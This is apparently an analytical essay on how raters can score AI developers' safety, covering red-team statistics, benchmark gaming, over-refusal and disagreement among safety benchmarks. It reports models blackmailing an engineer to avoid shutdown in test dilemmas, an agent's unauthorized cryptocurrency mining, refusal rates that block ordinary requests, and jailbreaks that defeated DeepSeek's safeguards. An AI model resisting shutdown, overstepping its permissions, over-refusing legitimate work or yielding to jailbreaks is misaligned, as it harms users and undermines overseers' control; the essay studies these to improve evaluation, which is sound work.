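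Even with severity grades, counting incidents would penalise the companies that look for them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. A rater could instead use the grades to decide which failures a company must fix, and then check how thoroughly it fixed them.

Graders also have to agree with each other, and the percentage of matching labels overstates how much they do. Suppose two graders each label 20% of findings severe and give the same label 76% of the time. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and when one grader calls a finding severe, the other agrees only 40% of the time. Raters should have at least two people grade each finding without knowing which company it concerns, and publish how often the graders agree on severe findings.

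The amount of overlap between two red teams can show how much both have missed. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 of them are the same, the usual estimate of the total is

total flaws ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If two teams found exactly the same flaws, they might simply have used the same toolkit.

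OpenAI could already supply data for this, because Irregular and the US and UK government institutes all tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. But some of the government findings are still private, and the teams would have to describe flaws in a common format before anyone could match the flaws they found.

Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment estimated a doubled rate, which implies that some did not. A rater would learn more from the spread of their individual estimates than from the majority view alone.

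Using one tester for every company avoids differences in standards between teams. METR tried this in a pilot, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all assessed in the same four weeks. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This makes the pilot a better model for ratings than the deeper November study, which covered one company and left out most of its best evidence. But any blind spot or bias of a single tester affects every grade, so a second team should repeat a sample of the work.

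In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to verify or audit safety claims. Companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection applies mostly to judgments on safety cases, since a red team that jailbreaks a model proves that its safeguards can fail without needing such a method. For now, raters can include proven failures and measured rates in a score. They should print reviewers' judgments next to the score, with the reviewers' reasons and a note of any evidence the company withheld.

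### Illinois's annual audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so.

The audits check compliance with the law, not how well a model resists attack. A company could pass with safeguards that an expert breaks in ten minutes, as the UK institute's red-teamer did with one system. For a rating, a clean audit is therefore a process indicator. Audits could still make red-team results more trustworthy if the auditors also confirmed which version of the model was attacked and whether the company published all the testers' findings.

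## How developers can improve scores without reducing risk

An audit can confirm that a company reported its test results accurately, but an accurate score still misleads if the company worked on raising it rather than on reducing the risk. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, which says that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one as soon as it becomes a target.

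The original is more useful for ratings because it concerns a relationship, such as the one between jailbreak rates and misuse, that was observed when companies had little reason to manipulate the rate. Once companies are rewarded for a low rate, they will look for the easiest way to get one. If the easiest way is to improve safeguards, the relationship will hold. The damage done by turning a measure into a target therefore depends on how hard it is to lower the rate without improving safeguards, and a rater has some control over that.

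Suppose a model does badly on a jailbreak test that disguises harmful requests as fiction. The company could train the model to recognise dangerous requests in any disguise, which would be a real improvement. It could instead train the model to refuse stories like those in the test. This narrow fitting would improve the score, but an attacker using a different disguise would get the same help as before. Or the company could leave the model unchanged, run the test several times and publish the best result as if it were the only one, which would be misreporting. Only misreporting is dishonest, and companies can do a lot of narrow fitting without noticing.

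### Training on the test

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence about narrow fitting. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The researchers gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the rates of misbehaviour.

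The researchers first trained the model on data that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure, and the researchers trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation in each one. They also tried quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
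|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally good on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result of those they compared.

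When a company's score improves but its products seem no safer, outsiders can usually only guess why. In this study, the researchers started from one model, varied the training data, and measured both targeted and untargeted behaviour. Two models that scored about 1% had different audit results because of how they were trained, which violates Prentice's main condition for a surrogate endpoint.

The audit is still a test, and Anthropic built it, so the experiment doesn't show which model would do less harm in use. The released models provide some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

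Broader training can improve a score by actually improving the model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the test.

They still think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, because if that jailbreak really is the whole problem, fixing it is enough. Attackers reuse old tricks, so a patch has some value, but a rater should credit it only with closing that jailbreak.

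Singh and colleagues found a similar effect with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a program as the judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how far a score can rise when the training data resembles the test.

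### Refusing too much

Refusing too much also improves a jailbreak score, and it flattered Anthropic's prototype classifiers, which blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Refusing all requests on a subject prevents misuse but also denies help to biologists who need it. Refusing requests at random improves the score but does little to prevent misuse. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, and the company makes its model refuse 44% of all requests at random. The single-attempt success rate falls from 10% to 5.6%, but the chance that someone succeeds at least once in 50 attempts only falls from 99.5% to 94.4%.

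Real refusals fall between these cases, since filters tend to block whatever looks dangerous. A jailbreak rate alone can't show whether a company has learned to distinguish a poisoner from a toxicologist or simply refuses both.

### Submitting the luckiest version

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before choosing one to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 and the startup Reka had one. Companies could withdraw a version without its score appearing publicly.

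Picking the best of several versions improves the score even if all of them are equally good. Take a jailbreak test with 400 requests and one attempt at each, and a company whose versions all have a true attack success rate of 20%. Chance gives each measured rate a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the company tests n versions and reports the lowest rate, then on average

reported rate ≈ true rate − cₙ × standard error

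where cₙ is the average distance between the best of n random draws and the mean of a bell curve, in standard errors.

| Versions tested (n) | cₙ | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 18.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.5% |

With 27 versions, the company can report a rate a fifth lower than the true rate without making anything safer. Most of that reduction comes from the first ten versions. A larger test would make the reduction smaller, because quadrupling the number of requests halves the standard error.

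To see whether developers can gain points on the real LMArena leaderboard by submitting a model more than once and keeping the highest score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores don't really differ because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, but a company that can keep the higher score still gains 17 points.

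The two sides disagree more sharply about how much a company could gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The values of cₙ allow a rough check of these claims. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27. LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5. If the margins on the identical copies are 95% intervals, they imply about 10, and the best of 27 copies would then gain around 20 points. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 or 20 points, not 100, unless each version gets very few votes.

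*Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical part of the leaderboard's reply, also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. It argues that if one version really is better, helping the company find it is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. I think this only partly answers the problem for safety tests.

Retesting on fresh data removes the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of a narrow fit to one kind of attack. If one of 27 versions of a model happens to resist the kind of attack used in the test, it will keep scoring well however many new attacks of that kind the testers try.

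### Switching versions and choosing results

The Llama 4 model that ranked near the top of the LMArena leaderboard differed from the one Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the leaderboard. It attributed the episode to Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy, so Meta may not have intended to deceive.

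A safety test offers the same opportunity. A company could submit a model with strict filters, then loosen them when customers complain about refusals. Ordinary updates can also make the released version differ from the tested one, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. LMArena defended its rules by pointing out that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison replied that this misses the main problem, because a company that can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best has a strong incentive to game the rankings. The public also never sees the withdrawn scores, which would show how well the company's models usually do.

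A company can also choose which test results to publish. Suppose two companies are equally safe and each has an even chance of doing better on any given test. Over five independent tests, each company has a 97% chance of winning at least one, which it can then advertise. Real tests partly measure the same things, which lowers this figure, but a published win is still weak evidence if readers don't know how many tests the company ran. On dangerous-capability tests, where a low score looks safer, a company can also get a favorable result by putting little effort into the testing.

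Raters can pick the tests themselves instead of leaving the choice to developers. The Future of Life Institute does this for current harms, using Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR benchmarks, TrustLLM, and benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. But developers then know which tests to prepare for.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A company's safety score can also rise just because its models get more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

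Researchers gave each model a general capability score, based on the pattern that explained most of the variation across a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with the ranking by capability. Among 26 chat models, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Both had been used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench was about as much a capability test as they were.

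Ren and colleagues found that scores on many other safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, and recommended that new benchmarks report this correlation. A rating based on such tests could mostly reward the company with the biggest models, although the correlation may also arise because the companies with the most capable models spend the most on safety. A test that measured nothing would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

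Later evidence suggests that jailbreak tests are less affected by this problem. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. The two analyses used different models and statistics, so the comparison is rough.

### When companies want a worse score

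If a limit on AI development depends on a capability score, companies gain by making their models look weaker. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits, based partly on perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss), where the loss on each token is −ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

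A model that predicts text better has lower perplexity. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one drawback is that a company could avoid the limit, while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't.

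*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing the letter. Subtler changes would be harder to spot. If a model gave one token in 20 a thousandth of the probability it should, its average loss would rise by 0.35 and its perplexity by about 41%, even though its predictions for the other 19 were as good as before.

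Perplexity also doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's figures for some older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

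Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit. They consider a perplexity limit easier to enforce than a demand for a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a number, and they expect people to notice the worst abuses. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little to recover any ability the company has hidden. Even then, auditors may struggle to decide what counts as cheating, because a company might have good technical reasons to change how its model splits text into tokens, and that can also change perplexity.

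### What the countermeasures cost

Hidden tests stop companies from training on the exact questions, but they wouldn't have revealed the narrow fitting in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. The training data there consisted of new dilemmas similar to the test, so a secret set of the same kind would have shown the same improvement. Raters need hidden tests that differ in kind from the public ones, as the separate audit did.

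Test questions also don't stay secret once a rater puts them to a model running on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. Singh and colleagues note that such companies can collect all the prompts their models get on Arena. A rater would have to replace the questions after each round or trust the company not to keep them.

The main drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't rerun them or find their mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to read one set of "harmful" requests, and only because of that did they discover that it included innocent questions about dating apps. It would help if testers published questions after retiring them, although by then the companies may have withdrawn the models. A second tester could check the current questions in confidence, but the public would have to trust both testers.

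Rotating the questions makes trends harder to follow, because a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, as with Bin Safi's two sets of requests. To adjust for the difference, the rater can run both sets on the same models for one round, which doubles the cost of that round. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company's progress, but keeping indicators also gives companies more time to prepare for them.

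A rater with both public and hidden test requests can treat a gap between a model's results on the two sets as a warning sign. If the model gives harmful help on 2% of the public requests and 12% of the hidden ones, either the company has fitted it to the public set or the hidden set is harder. Testing a model that predates the public set can help show which. Kutasov and colleagues used similar timing when they chose models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario.

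To address variant selection, Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, though companies would lose some useful private feedback. A simpler rule for safety tests would be to run the official test once, on fresh questions, after the company has chosen its model. In the example with 27 versions, the one that scored 16% by luck would then score 20% on average, like the others.

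A rater can use anonymous accounts to check whether customers get the same safeguards as official testers. To distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 10% with the usual 80% power, the rater would need to send about 435 requests through anonymous accounts and another 435 through official access. Sending hundreds of harmful requests breaks most companies' terms and may get the accounts suspended, so the rater would need many accounts and legal permission. A company could agree in advance to anonymous tests at unannounced times. Testers would still need helpful-only models and other special access to measure capability.

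To discourage over-refusal, raters can pair the attack success rate with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model with a 2% attack success rate that refuses 30% of harmless requests isn't obviously better than one with rates of 4% and 3%, and any formula that merges the two numbers relies on an unstated judgment about how much inconvenience safety is worth. Raters could make a cleaner comparison by having each company set its filters to refuse, say, 1% of harmless requests, and then comparing attack success rates. Experts would have to spend time writing harmless requests that come close to dangerous ones, and companies could fit their models to those requests too.

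Checks after release catch switched versions and lucky scores. Since September 2025, LMArena has labeled the scores of models it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under the stricter terms in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies that want a public score before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them.

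Repeating a safety test need not cost much. FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks on Grok cost about $3,650, so repeating it monthly would cost about $44,000 a year. Delay is a bigger problem, because customers may have relied on the old score for weeks before a new test shows that it no longer applies.

Penalties work only if companies expect to be caught. If a false report is worth $1 million to a company and has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $10 million to remove the incentive. Heavy penalties also make companies cautious about publishing anything the law doesn't require. And they can punish an honest disagreement about the rules, which is how LMArena described Meta's case.

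Such penalties don't apply to narrow fitting, because the reported score is true. A rater could ask each company to sign a statement that lists every version it tested and every safety test it ran, and discloses whether it trained on those tests or anything similar. Anthropic volunteered this information about training for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and lowering its rating for doing so would discourage other companies from disclosing it. The penalty should apply to false statements. If a company discloses that it trained on something close to the test, the rater can set that score aside and use a different test.

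## Whether the tests agree with one another and with recorded harm

A rater who replaces one test with another may get a different ranking, because tests presented as measures of safety often rank the same models differently. Agreement between tests wouldn't prove that any of them predicts harm, since they could all share a flaw. But when two tests rank the same companies differently, at most one of the rankings can match the companies' order by overall risk.

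### Four sets of benchmarks

The Future of Life Institute gave its graders results from four sets of benchmarks for eight of the nine companies, but had no scores for Meta's Muse Spark. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, including one of jailbreak resistance and one of social bias. AIR-Bench, which Stanford also runs, has 5,694 test items in 314 categories of risk and reports the share of requests that a model properly refuses. TrustLLM covers six qualities, from truthfulness to privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, and a lower average is safer.

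| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
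| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Qwen leads on HELM Safety, GLM on AIR-Bench, and Claude on the other two. A rank correlation shows how far two tests agree overall. It is 1 if they put the companies in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Tied companies share the average of their ranks, which takes a slightly longer calculation.

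| Pair of tests | All eight companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| HELM Safety and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| HELM Safety and CAIS | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| AIR-Bench and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| AIR-Bench and CAIS | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| TrustLLM and CAIS | 0.74 | 0.60 |

All the correlations are positive, but much of the agreement comes from Mistral, which is last on all four tests. Without it, the average correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.49, and none of the correlations reaches the level needed for significance at 5%, which is about 0.79 for a rank correlation with seven companies. An insurer could use any of these tests to avoid the worst company, but would have little basis for pricing the other seven.

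Seven or eight companies are also too few to show that the tests disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. The median correlation between the benchmarks in that audit was only 0.22.

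### Inside the averages

Some of the institute's averages don't match the scores behind them. Gemini's published HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its score of 0.00 on the bias test BBQ. Its other four scores were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.75, so the average of all five is 0.70. Using that figure would drop Gemini from a tie for fourth place to seventh and raise the correlation between HELM Safety and AIR-Bench from 0.47 to 0.64.

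Leaving out Gemini's zero on BBQ was probably sensible. BBQ questions offer three answers, so random guessing would get about a third right, and a zero most likely means that the scoring program couldn't read Gemini's answers. But Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14, also well below chance, counted in full. If BBQ is dropped for every company, Mistral rises to about 0.81 and the correlation between the two Stanford tests falls to 0.24. GLM, which leads AIR-Bench, then comes last with about 0.77.

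It is also doubtful that BBQ measures bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ gives an order closer to that of reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. A typical question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly.

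The institute lists Gemini's overall AIR-Bench score as 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas that make up the test are all between 0.81 and 0.85. No weighted average of those four scores could be as low as 0.77. Grok's average is also 0.77, so somebody may have copied the wrong figure. Qwen's CAIS average leaves out the red-teaming test for agents because Qwen has no score there. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored between 90 and 91 on that test. A similar score would raise Qwen's average to about 62 and, because lower is better, drop it from fifth place to seventh.

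Other gaps between scores are probably real. Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 on HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety that tests jailbreak resistance, where 1 is best. It scored 90.1 on the CAIS red-teaming test, where 100 is worst. That test includes attempts to misuse an AI agent or slip it malicious instructions, and a model can refuse harmful requests in a chat but still obey harmful instructions when it acts as an agent. Grok also had by far the best score for avoiding gratuitous harm in text adventure games, 3.9 against 17.2 for the next model. A rater who used only one test could rank Grok as the safest of the eight models or nearly the least safe, depending on the test.

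GLM's results are harder to explain. It refuses 94% of AIR-Bench requests and scores only 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests, so it appears to refuse too much. A model that does so should score well on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, but GLM has the lowest score on that test.

Evaluators and developers can disagree about which questions a model should refuse. CAIS tests models on expert virology questions that its reviewers think a model should refuse. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 and Grok 4.3 scored 43.9, presumably the percentage that each failed to refuse, since lower is better. But when Timm and colleagues tried to break these models' safeguards, only Grok's failed. OpenAI may set a different threshold for refusal, because troubleshooting advice also helps legitimate virologists.

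### Why safety tests disagree

One reason the tests disagree is that they score responses differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies, then scored the same responses with each benchmark's judge and rubric. For one benchmark's prompts, its own scoring method marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four methods marked between 12% and 45% unsafe.

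Changing the scoring typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this as suggestive because they had only 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whatever the combination of prompts and scoring, as Mistral does in the institute's tables. Models in the middle moved much more, one finance model across nine ranks. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

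In a larger study, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, were often weakly correlated. Two benchmarks were more alike if both used an AI judge than if both measured the same concept. A rater who finds that three tests agree should therefore check whether they use the same kind of judge before treating them as three separate pieces of evidence.

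Tests of AI agents disagree even more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how twelve recent models ranked on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a target. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25, and these four had a W of 0.10.

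GPT-5.4 was among the safest on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.04, but got the worst possible score of 1.00 on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm, with 0.74, and the safest on AgentDojo, with 0.40. The study's explanation is that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. According to the study, the result isn't noise, because models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

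AgentDojo's attack success rates could also be inverted. The study calculates them as one minus a "security" score. If that score counted successful attacks instead of successful defences, every rate would be reversed, but the workplaces would still agree with one another. The study's strongest correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53. The published numbers can't settle this, but the fact that three leading models scored exactly 1.00 is reason enough to check the raw results. InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison either way, because ten of the twelve models scored zero on it.

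Low agreement between tests doesn't always mean that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not occur together, and a baby with a weak pulse needs help whatever its colour. Similarly, if a company guards well against biological misuse and badly against fraud, a high score on one and a low score on the other are both accurate, and raters should not expect a test of one to predict the other. Averaging the scores is a problem because the ranking then depends on the weights.

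*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a rating depends on the weight given to each area. It ran 121 models through 46 tests in nine areas of safety, security and privacy. Qwen3.5-27B had the best score for jailbreak resistance, 99.5 out of 100, but only 48.4 for privacy. GPT-4o had the best privacy score, 91.1, but 51.4 for jailbreak resistance. Claude 3.5 had the top score for refusing harmful requests but also refused about a third of harmless ones. Across all models, jailbreak resistance correlated at −0.39 with answering harmless requests, which supports reporting the two together.

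They then weighted the nine areas according to six sets of priorities, such as those of a hospital or a programming tool. When the priorities changed, an average of 27% of pairs among the top 15 models changed order, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. The broad tiers were much more stable, even with 10,000 random sets of weights. This is fairly encouraging for letter grades but discouraging for exact ranks. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight, and a user with other priorities could reasonably reorder companies whose totals are close.

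### A model that refused every direct request

The sharpest disagreement was between FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every harmful request they sent directly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three simple jailbreaks, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain.

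The easiest attack took about 15 minutes and the hardest took two and a half hours. For the easiest, a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker got useful answers.

A rater who tested only direct requests would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro a perfect score. That score is somewhat useful, because many people who ask for dangerous help will give up after a refusal, but it doesn't measure the risk from anyone willing to spend 15 minutes searching for a jailbreak. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't fix the copies people already have.

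The institute gave the same model intermediate scores of 0.68 on HarmBench and 0.78 on AIR-Bench. All these figures could be accurate for the requests and attacks each test used. A disagreement this large is useful to a rater because it shows that DeepSeek had taught the model to recognise dangerous requests but not to keep refusing them when attacked.

### Good scores and serious incidents

The institute's reviewers warned that products from companies with strong benchmark scores have also caused serious harm. One described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality". The clearest case is xAI, which got an F for Current Harms even though Grok had the third-best CAIS average and tied for fourth on HELM Safety. The reviewers mainly criticised xAI because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million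 sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed its users and later announced restrictions, but journalists found that the separate Grok app could still produce such images.

Grok scored 0.70 on the part of AIR-Bench that includes child sexual abuse material, and only Mistral scored lower, at 0.42. This is weak evidence that the test predicts harm. The institute retrieved the scores at the end of May 2026, months after the scandal broke in January, so they don't show that a low score preceded the harm. AIR-Bench tests what a model writes, while the harm came from an image generator. And Mistral has no comparable incident in the institute's record, despite its lower score.

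Companies with high scores also have serious incidents on record. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they say ChatGPT contributed to, and Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company after a shooting at a university. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign. It believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them.

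The entries in this record differ too much for a count to be meaningful. Some are allegations that no court has tested. Others describe companies as victims, as in the theft of Mistral's source code. Meta's entry includes a $375 million penalty for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, but Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of that trial, and it is unclear how much of the penalty relates to AI. An Alibaba agent's unauthorized attempt to mine cryptocurrency appears under the same heading as deaths.

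### Why harm is hard to trace to a model

Even a cleaner record would need a denominator. The number of harms that people record depends on more than how safe the model is:

recorded harms = users × harms per user × share of harms that someone traces to the model

Suppose company A has 500 million users and causes one serious harm a year for every 10 million of them, or 50 in all. Investigators trace 40% of these, so its record shows 20. Company B has 20 million users and causes one a year for every million, or 20 in all. It keeps few logs, so investigators trace only 10%, and its record shows 2. Company A's record therefore shows ten times as many harms as company B's, even though company A causes a tenth as many per user.

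Developers' own reports have the same weakness. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses it has stopped, and Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign after detecting the campaign through its own monitoring. A company that doesn't look for misuse has nothing to report. The developer of an open model can't see what people do with copies they run themselves, so it will report little however dangerous the model is. Critics complained that Anthropic's account lacked the technical detail other security teams would need to check it.

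Government reports cover attacks that developers miss, but they seldom name the model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described an increase in these attacks since September. The agency blamed attack software built for security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller buys access to a company's model and sells it on, which hides the real customer. An investigator may therefore identify the attack software without knowing whose model the attacker used.

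Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements may be right, because the November attacks used familiar weaknesses and could increase without any rise in the use of newly found ones. But a rater who checked scores against harm at the start of the month might have reached a different conclusion from one who checked at the end.

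Attackers also choose their model, and Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model can look for another. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 attackers split evenly between company A, whose safeguards stop 99% of them, and company B, whose safeguards stop 10%.

| | Succeed with A | Succeed with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 5 | 450 | 455 |
| Everyone who fails tries the other model | 5.5 | 895.5 | 901 |
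| The same, but A's safeguards are as weak as B's | 495 | 495 | 990 |

Switching makes the test look like a better guide to where harm happens, because nearly all the harm moves to B. But with switching, A's excellent safeguards prevent much less harm than one would expect from the test. They reduce the total number of successful attacks by 89, from 990 to 901, compared with 445 if nobody switched. A legislator would care about this total, though an insurer that covers only A would look at A's own record.

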